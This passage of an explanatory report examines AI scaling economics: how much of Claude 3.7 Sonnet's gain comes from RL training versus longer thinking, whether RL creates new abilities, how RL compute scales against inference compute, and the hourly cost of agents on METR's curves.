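Others soon solved more of the problems, bringing the total to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). Many of those solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. At least some of the problems Astra failed on were therefore solvable. Outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI used to tell whether a better model or more compute made the difference, and Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results.

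## Splitting the gains of Claude 3.7 Sonnet between training and longer thinking

A reasoning model has had RL training that its predecessor lacked, and it also writes much more before answering. A chart of one model at several budgets can't show how much of its lead over the older model comes from each change. The split matters because longer answers cost more every time the model is used. In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the two effects for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and concluded that most of the gain came from longer thinking.

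### Comparing the models at equal length

The comparison needs a base model, meaning the model as it was before the RL training. Ord assumed that this was the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using Epoch AI's test results, he worked in four steps:

1. Plot accuracy against the number of output tokens on a log-x chart, with a point for each setting of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Draw a trend line through those points.
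3. Add Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measure how far it lies below the line. This gap is the training gain, the improvement that RL training brings if answers get no longer.
4. Count the rest of the improvement, up to the reasoning model's best score, as the inference gain.

| Test | Training gain | Inference gain | Share from inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
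| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and cost about 30 times as much. Since log10(30) is about 1.48, the slope is

28/1.48 ≈ 19 points per decade

or nearly 6 points for each doubling. The training gain on MATH is therefore worth about one doubling of the tokens.

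The 82% applies only at full length. On the same line, a user who allowed twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tokens would get about 6 points each from training and inference. At ten times the tokens, inference would account for about 76% of the gain.

### Why Epoch AI put the split near half

Ord took his choice of models from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, in which Anson Ho and Arden Berg had found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. They measured the gain in pre-training compute instead of percentage points. They fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to test scores, then used it to estimate how much more compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model. For the two Claude models, they estimated roughly ten times as much, with a range from 1 to 100. If the two sources contributed equally to a tenfold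 gain, each contributed a factor of about 3.2, because the factors multiply.

To isolate the effect of training, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode off. But even with thinking mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons in its visible answer and writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty. Ord counts the extra tokens as inference.

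On MATH, the split depends heavily on whether gains from longer visible answers are credited to training. On Ord's line, using two to three times the tokens adds 6 to 9 points, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off should score 12 to 15 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Crediting all of that to training raises its share of the 34-point gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%. On GPQA Diamond, the same change raises training's share from 37% to at least half. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the longer visible answers, and the different units may explain the rest.

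Ord's treatment is better for working out costs, since visible tokens cost as much as hidden ones. But it extrapolates the line beyond the data, because even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers are longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer as briefly as Claude 3.5 Sonnet without losing accuracy, the training gain on MATH would be 12 to 15 points instead of 6. If its accuracy fell faster than the line predicts, the training gain could be close to zero. Someone could test this by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to keep its answers short.

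### Limits of a single comparison

The choice of base model is a guess, which Ho and Berg compare to reading tea leaves. They rely on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Ord argues that a mistake here would only strengthen his conclusion, because if the true base model was already better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some of what he counts as a training gain came from other improvements. His argument holds as long as the true base model's answers were about as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If they were longer, he would have overstated the inference gain too.

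Ord acknowledges that a straight line fits poorly near 0% or 100%. This matters most on the mock AIME, where the base model scored close to zero. An S-curve flattens near zero, so it passes further above the base model's score and gives a larger training gain. Ord found that the inference gain was still substantially larger than the training gain whichever S-curve he fitted.

A more serious limitation is that he used only one pair of models, on three tests of mathematics and science. Other suitable pairs are hard to find. DeepSeek-V3, for example, isn't a clean baseline for DeepSeek-R1 because, as Ho and Berg point out, V3 learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1.

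The result also wouldn't hold on every test. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tested models' understanding of humour and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse when its thinking budget rose above the minimum of 1,024 tokens. Ho and Berg found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked. Reasoning models showed little improvement on GeoBench, for instance, which tests whether a model can guess where a photo was taken.

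### A gain that needs both causes

Even with perfect data, the split would depend on how one chooses to credit gains that require both training and longer thinking. Ord says that RL training teaches the model to make productive use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't had that training and would probably gain much less from writing 30 times as much.

Suppose it would gain x points on MATH. The table gives each combination's score relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score.

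| | Short answers | 30 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the RL training | 0 | x |
| With the RL training | 6 | 34 |

Ord adds the training first, which brings 6 points, and then longer thinking, which brings 28. If longer thinking were added first and brought x points, training would get the remaining 34 − x. Both calculations are correct, but 28 − x of the points appear only when the model has both the training and longer thinking. Ord's order credits these points to longer thinking, and the reverse order credits them to training.

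| Order | Training, if x = 0 | Longer thinking, if x = 0 | Training, if x = 10 | Longer thinking, if x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training first (Ord) | 6 | 28 | 6 | 28 |
| Longer thinking first | 34 | 0 | 24 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 20 | 14 | 15 | 19 |

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet could make no use of the extra tokens, crediting the interaction to training would raise training's share of the gain from 18% to 100%. Averaging the two shares, a common way to divide a joint gain, would give training 59%. Removing the training would eliminate the whole 34-point gain, and removing the extra tokens would eliminate 28 points of it. Those losses add up to 62 points, more than the gain itself, so it makes little sense to ask which cause produced most of it.

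Nobody has published x for this pair, but other results suggest that it is small on contest mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, gained about 4 points on the AIME from a vote among 64 answers. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained as little on the mock AIME, the interaction would account for about 41 of the 49 points there.

*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports larger gains when an answer key picks the best of several attempts. The study included the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet among its conventional models, those not trained for long reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o, the weakest model, with five attempts came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. On the AIME, where guessing rarely works, a large gap remained.

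Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that more RL training lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's. If so, x is zero on those tasks. Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that these gains come largely through longer outputs, so users still have to pay for them.

Ord's calculation is therefore better evidence of how much of the gain users must pay extra for than of what caused it. On MATH, users get 28 of the 34 points only if they pay for far more tokens, however the credit is divided between training and longer thinking. Redwood Research's distinction between inference scaling and larger tasks doesn't change this, because the exam questions stayed the same size.

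### What base models can do with many attempts

A related dispute is whether RL training gives a model new abilities or helps it find solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models' coverage after k attempts before and after RL training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

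The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt. But the base models' coverage rose faster with more attempts, and they overtook the trained models after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL training, while coverage at 256 attempts fell.

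Success rates on individual problems help explain this. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% or at zero, and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%. The model now reliably solved many problems it used to solve occasionally, but it had stopped solving some others. Extra attempts therefore solved fewer additional problems, so its coverage curve was flatter.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL training mainly makes sampling more efficient and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. But they found that a distilled model, which learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts.

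Lucky guesses are again the obvious objection. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning on AIME problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one correct chain of thought on five of six problems, compared with four of six for the trained model. This sample is very small, and the programming results are stronger evidence because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

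*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with an RL-trained version of it. It counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and had another language model check the reasoning several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts, although the base model caught up again by the usual measure, which checks only the answer.

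The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics problems, while the model's training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The study also covers only one pair of models and depends on an AI judge that can make mistakes, though the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

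They also explain why a reward for right answers alone should improve reasoning. Let p be the share of the model's chains of thought that are correct, α the chance that a correct chain leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for a flawed chain. GRPO, a common RL method, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. The average advantage of a correct chain is then

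(1 − p)(α − β)/σ

where σ measures how much the rewards vary within the group. Correct chains gain an advantage whenever they are more likely than flawed ones to give the right answer. If every attempt fails, σ is zero and the method has nothing to learn from. The formula therefore explains how training makes sound reasoning more common, but it doesn't show how a model could learn to solve a problem it never gets right.

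Longer training might help. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, found new reasoning patterns after RL training but also some loss of coverage. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one subject. Another 2025 paper, *AceReason-Nemotron*, conflicts more directly with Yue and colleagues' results. It reported higher coverage up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead on a programming benchmark.

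### Evidence from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for this kind of RL training.) Some became solvable during training, both on the training subject and on a separate benchmark. As training continued, a growing number of other problems that had been solvable no longer were. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right about the same training run, because the result depends on when someone measures it.

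Some of those problems might have been solved without any training. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. In another experiment in the paper, which avoids this difficulty, training only on the problems with no successes in eight attempts raised total coverage above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

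*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL training creates new abilities by improving the steps a model can already do. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so in practice it can't solve it. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 12% of the time.

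Whether a solution was "already in" the base model depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution after enough attempts, so they limit their claim to realistic numbers, such as 128 or 1,024. By that standard, a solution that the base model finds once in a million attempts counts as new.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL training without outside help mainly changes how often a model reaches solutions it could already find, while distillation and search can add new ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the debate unresolved.

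These studies also help with the unknown x in the Claude comparison, which depends on whether the user has a verifier. RL training that makes the first answer right is worth far more to a user without one, because a user with a verifier could achieve a lot with many attempts by a base model. How far this applies to Claude is uncertain, because most of the experiments use open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

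The split for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't show what another round of training would do. Ord considers this the more important question, and says that ten times as much RL training might move the trend line, change its slope or allow longer chains of thought. Outsiders can't easily measure these effects, because a new release also includes improvements from other sources, which would look like training gains. Training can also make answers shorter. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. A model that reaches the same score with fewer tokens lies above the old trend line, so the saving would count as a training gain under Ord's method.

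## What the o1 training panel implies about reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1 announcement also included a plot of accuracy against RL training compute. A company pays for training only once, so if more RL could replace longer thinking, users would get the same accuracy without buying extra tokens every time. Ord concluded in October 2025 that RL mostly can't replace longer thinking, because a tenfold increase in RL compute raised o1's accuracy only about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and RL would soon stop being cheap for companies.

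### Half the slope, 10,000 times the compute

Ord reads o1's AIME accuracy as rising from about 33% to 66% when RL compute grows a hundredfold. The same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Because the slope for RL is about half as steep, matching the gain from inference would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or about 10,000 times the RL compute.

Ord's 10,000-fold figure is rounded. A gain of 33 points from a hundredfold increase in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate a gain of 60 points would take a little over 4,000 times the compute. Measuring accuracy as odds gives almost exactly Ord's figure. The hundredfold increase raises the odds of a correct answer from about 0.5 to about 2, a factor of four. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so RL compute has to grow a hundredfold twice. The odds therefore grow as RL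 compute to the power of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for inference compute.

A month later, Ord published the paper version of his argument, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which reproduces a newer OpenAI version of the chart with relative amounts of compute marked on both axes. These marks confirm that each panel spans a hundredfold range, though the absolute amounts are still missing.

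The training panel also doesn't show how long o1's answers were at each stage of training. If they grew longer, part of the gain came from the added length, which users pay for at every use, and RL alone improved the model less than the slope suggests.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's launch video for o3 showed a longer training curve, for another version of the AIME. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and one more for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the rate in the o1 panel. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,000 times the compute. This is Ord's best check, because the curve covers almost the whole range that he had extrapolated to. But the last part of the curve is for o3, which may have differed from o1 in more than its RL compute.

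Token counts provide another check. If ten times the RL compute is worth half an order of magnitude of inference compute (a factor of √10, or about three), it should let a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. Ord puts o3's RL compute at about ten times o1's, and on OpenAI's chart o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 also matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond.

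The GPT-5 result is weaker support because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. Both comparisons also include any other improvements between releases, such as a better base model or better training tasks. If those helped, the extra RL compute alone saved less than two-thirds of the tokens.

A threefold saving only shifts the curve to the left. But the company pays for the shift once, and every later answer of the same quality costs about a third as much if the price per token stays the same.

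### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

Ord next estimates how much more RL compute would be needed for a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. He assumes each generation used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the last, and that 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he squares the 1,000 and gets 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

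The exchange rate between training and inference is the weakest of these assumptions. One source for it is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 versions of the game-playing program AlphaZero to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board, and varied how many positions the program searched before each move at test time. Ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the search. At that rate, 100 times the training compute would replace about 225 times the inference compute, not 1,000 times.

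Ord's other source is *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). They estimated that, for tasks involving sequential reasoning, 100 to 1,000 times the inference compute could replace about 100 times the training compute. Ord used the top of that range. They also repeated the Hex experiment and found that the rate depends on how good the player is. For weak players, reducing training compute tenfold required slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude more search. For strong players, only 1.1 orders of magnitude more search replaced 1.6 orders of magnitude of training. At that rate, about 24 times the inference compute would replace 100 times the training compute.

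Both studies predate reasoning models, but MIRI has since made a similar comparison on GPQA Diamond. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens to match a score that the larger model reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many, close to Jones's figure for Hex. (MIRI gives the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but its token counts don't support that.)

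Ord had earlier allowed for a wider range. He wrote in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times the inference compute often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more pre-training. At that rate, 100 times the training compute is equivalent to between 100 and 10,000 times the inference compute.

| Inference increase assumed to match 100 times the training | Basis | RL increase for one GPT generation |
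|---|---|---|
| 100 times | low end of both ranges | 10,000 times |
| 225 times | Jones, Hex | about 50,000 times |
| 1,000 times | Ord's choice, top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range | 1,000,000 times |
| 10,000 times | top of Ord's earlier range | 100,000,000 times |

The estimate could therefore be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. Even the lowest figure would be unaffordable for a company that already spends as much on RL as on pre-training, so Ord's practical conclusion still holds. That conclusion depends much more on the slope. If RL compute worked as well as inference compute, the squaring would be unnecessary, and a GPT-sized gain would take a few hundred or a thousand times as much RL compute.

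The calculation also combines results from a board game and a mathematics exam with the general improvement between GPT generations, but gains from RL may not spread that widely. Cheng and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other types of task one model's score rose while the other's fell. A millionfold increase in RL on mathematics therefore might not bring a general improvement like that between GPT generations.

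Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information a model has to learn from in RL. In pre-training, it gets feedback on every token it predicts, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens before learning only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that, for the same compute, RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information.

### Why RL used to be cheap

Scaling up RL was nevertheless cheap at first because companies began with so little of it. Ord's example assumes that o1's RL training cost 1% as much as its pre-training. Ten times as much RL for o3 would then have raised the total cost only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training cost. Khatri and colleagues report that RL training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, another early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training.

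| RL cost as a share of pre-training | Total training cost (pre-training = 1) | Total after ten times the RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord places the turning point around Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025 with a chart suggesting that its RL and pre-training used equal amounts of compute. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. By his estimate, RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by hundreds of thousands. In Ord's example, xAI would have to replace each chip in its 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of that size.

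Another tenfold increase in RL might still pay for itself. Suppose pre-training and RL each cost $1 billion. Ten times the RL adds $9 billion, and if the new model needs only a third of the tokens, it saves two-thirds of the inference bill. The increase therefore saves money if the bill would otherwise have exceeded $13.5 billion over the model's lifetime. The next tenfold increase would add $90 billion, and for the same proportional saving to cover it, the bill would have to exceed $135 billion even after the first reduction.

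For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers more than inference, but it suggests a large developer could justify the first step and would struggle to justify the second. RL therefore remains worthwhile after it stops being almost free, up to a point that depends on how much people use the model.

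### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agreed that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL for tasks a model can already solve with more inference. But it considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because Ord had read the slopes from a few dots on an axis without numbers, and such slopes often depend on details outsiders can't see.

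All the training curves come from one company and one mathematics contest, so they are weak evidence of how RL scales elsewhere. This is a bigger problem than the missing numbers, since the labelled version of the chart confirms the hundredfold range. The o3 curve also extends the evidence to four tenfold increases.

Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. It cites the study by Khatri and colleagues, in which a recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of their training cost, and that training tasks have probably improved since then.

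If OpenAI's RL slope doubled, it would match the inference slope, and going from 20% to 80% on the AIME would take 100 times the RL compute instead of 10,000 times.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Individual comparisons ran for roughly 3,500 to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the longest run for 100,000. For the standard version of ScaleRL, the fitted S-curve is

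pass rate = R0 + (0.61 − R0)/(1 + (2,542/C)^1.92)

where R0 is the pass rate before RL training and C is the RL compute in GPU-hours. The pass rate is the average share of correct answers on 1,000 mathematics problems that the researchers kept out of the training set.

This curve rises steeply but soon flattens, reaching half of its total gain by about 2,500 GPU-hours and 99% by about 25,000. After that, more training on the same problems is nearly useless. OpenAI's curve, by contrast, kept rising over four tenfold increases in compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why, so the steeper slope in the ScaleRL study doesn't necessarily mean that a developer could gain much more from further training.

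Some ways of raising the plateau take almost no extra compute. When Khatri and colleagues increased the numerical precision of the model's final layer, the plateau of the recipe they were using at the time rose from 52% to 61%. This supports Epoch AI's view that outsiders shouldn't treat one company's early curve as a general law.

Other ways of raising the plateau, such as longer answers and larger models, do require more inference compute per answer, which fits Ord's account. Increasing ScaleRL's output limit from 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens raised its plateau from 61% to 64.5%, but it took more than four times the RL compute to get halfway there. A larger model reached a plateau of 71% and overtook the small model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

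The comparison with GRPO also favours better algorithms, because the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours and ScaleRL combined many separate improvements. Undoing any single improvement from the combined method made less difference. For example, going back to an older loss function, the formula that training tries to optimise, lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. Developers can't count on finding another doubling. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the study used far less compute than o1 and o3.

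Ord's token comparisons offer some evidence on what happened at OpenAI. They include whatever algorithmic progress the company made between o1 and GPT-5, and the saving was still only about threefold per release. If GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, returns had not visibly improved by August 2025, but if it had less, they may have. The dispute over the slope therefore depends partly on how much more RL compute GPT-5 had than o3, which OpenAI hasn't published.

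### RL scaling laws in 2026

Later studies agree that RL can scale predictably, but not at a single rate. In RL curves that Meta published in 2026 for its model Muse Spark, the success rate on the training tasks rose in a straight line on a log-x chart. It rose both with one attempt and with the best of 16. However, Meta measured compute in training steps, so its chart doesn't show the cost of the gains.

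Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small agents in two video-game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared agents by Elo rating, the system used in chess, counting the agent with the higher game score as the winner. Each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by 241 points in Starpilot, which means winning odds of about 4 to 1, and by 224 points in Craftax. The trend allowed predictions at up to 100 times the training compute used to fit it. RL can thus bring substantial gains with each tenfold increase in compute, though the odds of beating a weaker agent aren't comparable with the odds of solving an AIME problem.

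The agents' average game scores, unlike their Elo ratings, didn't extrapolate well. Zheng and colleagues still describe the basic scaling behaviour of RL as "poorly understood" and argue that scaling laws needn't exist for every RL environment. The overall trend in the Craftax data predicted later results well, but part of the data didn't follow it. If RL can behave that irregularly in a game where researchers control the compute and scores, a slope from one mathematics exam is a weak basis for predicting results across six more tenfold increases in compute.

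### Ord's slowdown forecast

Ord's estimate of how much room was left for RL scaling rose slightly. In his October 2025 post, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from ten times the RL compute. In the November paper, he allowed for "another jump or two" from ten or 100 times. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he again saw room for about two tenfold increases, one before RL compute reached the size of pre-training and another after.

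In the same discussion he forecast that scaling up compute would matter substantially less than before, "maybe half as big a deal". He expected some slowing in 2026, though not necessarily much, and appreciable slowing from 2027. He said explicitly that he was not predicting that AI would improve at half the speed it otherwise would have. Pre-training, RL and inference each have their own dynamics, and he allowed that someone might find a new way to use compute.

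Benchmark results in 2026 show little sign of a slowdown. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped between July and September, and AI systems settled some Erdős problems. But Ord had already said that scores on tests that ignore cost might keep rising because companies spend more on inference, and that RL mainly improves the abilities developers can check and choose to train. His forecast for 2026 was mild enough that good benchmark results can hardly refute it, and it's too early to judge his stronger forecast for 2027.

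Compute is also still growing. According to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If that growth continues through 2027 while models improve more slowly, Ord's claim that compute now yields less improvement will look much stronger.

Slower growth in compute would make the result harder to interpret. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. Time horizons could therefore grow more slowly in 2027 even if each tenfold increase in compute were as useful as before.

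*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, predicts immense progress even if AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy. It assumes that algorithms make compute three times as effective each year and that hardware adds another factor of 1.4. Together, these would multiply effective compute by ten about every 1.6 years and by a million in a little under ten years, without the vast data centres in Ord's illustration.

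Ord's slowdown forecast depends heavily on whether the threefold rate applies to RL. He had used the same two rates to forecast the price of o3's ARC-AGI-1 score, and the price fell much faster than they implied, so there is no reason to treat them as an upper limit. But that forecast was about the cost of running models, while his slowdown forecast is about what additional compute can achieve at the frontier. Testing the slowdown forecast properly would require comparing two successive models at equal numbers of tokens, and developers would have to publish how much RL compute each model used.

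## METR's cost curves and the hourly price of an AI agent

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asks what the longer tasks cost. If costs grow faster than task length, new agents become less competitive with human workers even as they become more capable. Ord compares such progress to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible when cost is barely a constraint.

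### Why METR's total spending isn't the cost of a result

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed skilled people on most of 170 software tasks, which ranged from one second to 30 hours, and ran each AI agent about eight times on every task. They then fitted a curve for the agent's chance of success:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

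where t is the time people typically took and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for o3. These figures describe human working time, and an agent usually finishes several times faster.

Ord asked METR for the cost of its tests, expecting to plot cost against time horizon. METR told him this wouldn't work. It wants to know the best each model can do, so it keeps agents running until their performance stops improving, and it doesn't mind running them much longer than necessary. For example, METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Pricing the full budget would overstate the cost of a similar result about sixfold.

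### Lines of constant hourly cost

Ord therefore used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task, on logarithmic axes. The curve for human workers rises in a nearly straight line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten.

Write C for the cost in dollars and h for the time horizon in hours. The hourly cost is r = C/h, so

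log h = log C − log r

When cost and time horizon are both plotted on log scales, a fixed hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower hourly costs lie further to the left. For each model, Ord found the line with the lowest hourly cost that touches the model's curve, and he calls the point of contact the model's sweet spot. Just before this point, spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by more than 10%, and just after it, by less than 10%.

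Diminishing marginal returns set in before the sweet spot, not exactly at it, as Ord writes. On an S-shaped curve, the task length added by the next dollar peaks earlier, and by the sweet spot it has fallen to the average per dollar spent so far. The sweet spot still has the lowest cost per unit of task length, which is what his argument relies on.

Ord also marks a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more money lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. He acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

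| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | roughly the same at all lengths |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its plateau |

The GPT-5 figures imply a cost of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is about 24 times the money for 2.7 times the length. The two-hour task averages $120 an hour, the same as the human rate, but the extra 75 minutes cost $230, or $184 an hour, which is more than a person costs.

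Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that the METR trend is "partly driven by unsustainably increasing inference compute". If so, real-world use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

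### Estimated prices and late jumps

Ord lists several weaknesses in this analysis. He had only a handful of models, and he didn't calculate trend lines or plot hourly cost against release date. He was also puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than those of Anthropic and xAI, and noticed that METR seemed to have estimated their prices from o1's. He thought OpenAI's models might be several times cheaper.

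Errors in the estimated prices of o3 and GPT-5 could undo much of the result. Both models had long time horizons and high costs, so they contribute heavily to the correlation. If their true price was a third of the estimate, GPT-5's two-hour tasks cost $40 an hour instead of $120. Ord had already misjudged o3-preview's efficiency on the ARC-AGI puzzles because he relied on an estimated price.

A later METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, offers a partial check. Ord found that models with longer time horizons still used more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller. This supports his suspicion that the estimated prices were too high. However, METR warns that comparing token use between models is misleading because of differences in software. This problem affects any trend across models, including Ord's, but not the shape of a single model's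 curve.

Some curves also jump near their right-hand end. METR explains that its software reminds a model that has almost run out of tokens to submit its work. The model may therefore have had a good answer long before it submitted one, in which case its cost at full horizon looks too high.

### A spending limit is higher than the typical bill

For each token count on the token chart, METR counted every run that hadn't finished by then as a failure. If it drew the dollar chart the same way, each dollar amount on the horizontal axis is the most an agent may spend on any one task, though many tasks cost much less.

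Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks for $2 each and 20% of four-hour tasks for $8 each. Both kinds of task cost $2 per hour of human work. The fitted curve puts the agent's 50% time horizon at two hours, which is halfway between one and four on a logarithmic scale. But the agent reaches this horizon only if the spending limit per task is at least $8, since a lower limit would turn its four-hour successes into failures. Dividing the $8 limit by the two-hour horizon gives $4 an hour, twice the hourly cost of either kind of task.

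The error grows when the most expensive successes are on tasks much longer than the time horizon, which can happen near the top of a curve. It is therefore better to read Ord's figures for full horizons as the budget someone must be prepared to risk on each task than as the average price of an hour's work.

### Larger tasks or more compute for the same task

Redwood Research made the main reply to Ord's view that recent gains come from unsustainable spending. An agent's work can cost more because the agent spends more on the same task or because it takes on a larger task that needs more steps. Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of what a person would cost to do the same task.

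Suppose an agent completes a one-hour task for $6, while a person would charge $120. The table compares two ways the agent's cost per task could rise tenfold.

| | Task length | Agent's cost | Human cost | Agent's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| Larger task | 10 hours | $60 | $1,200 | 5% |
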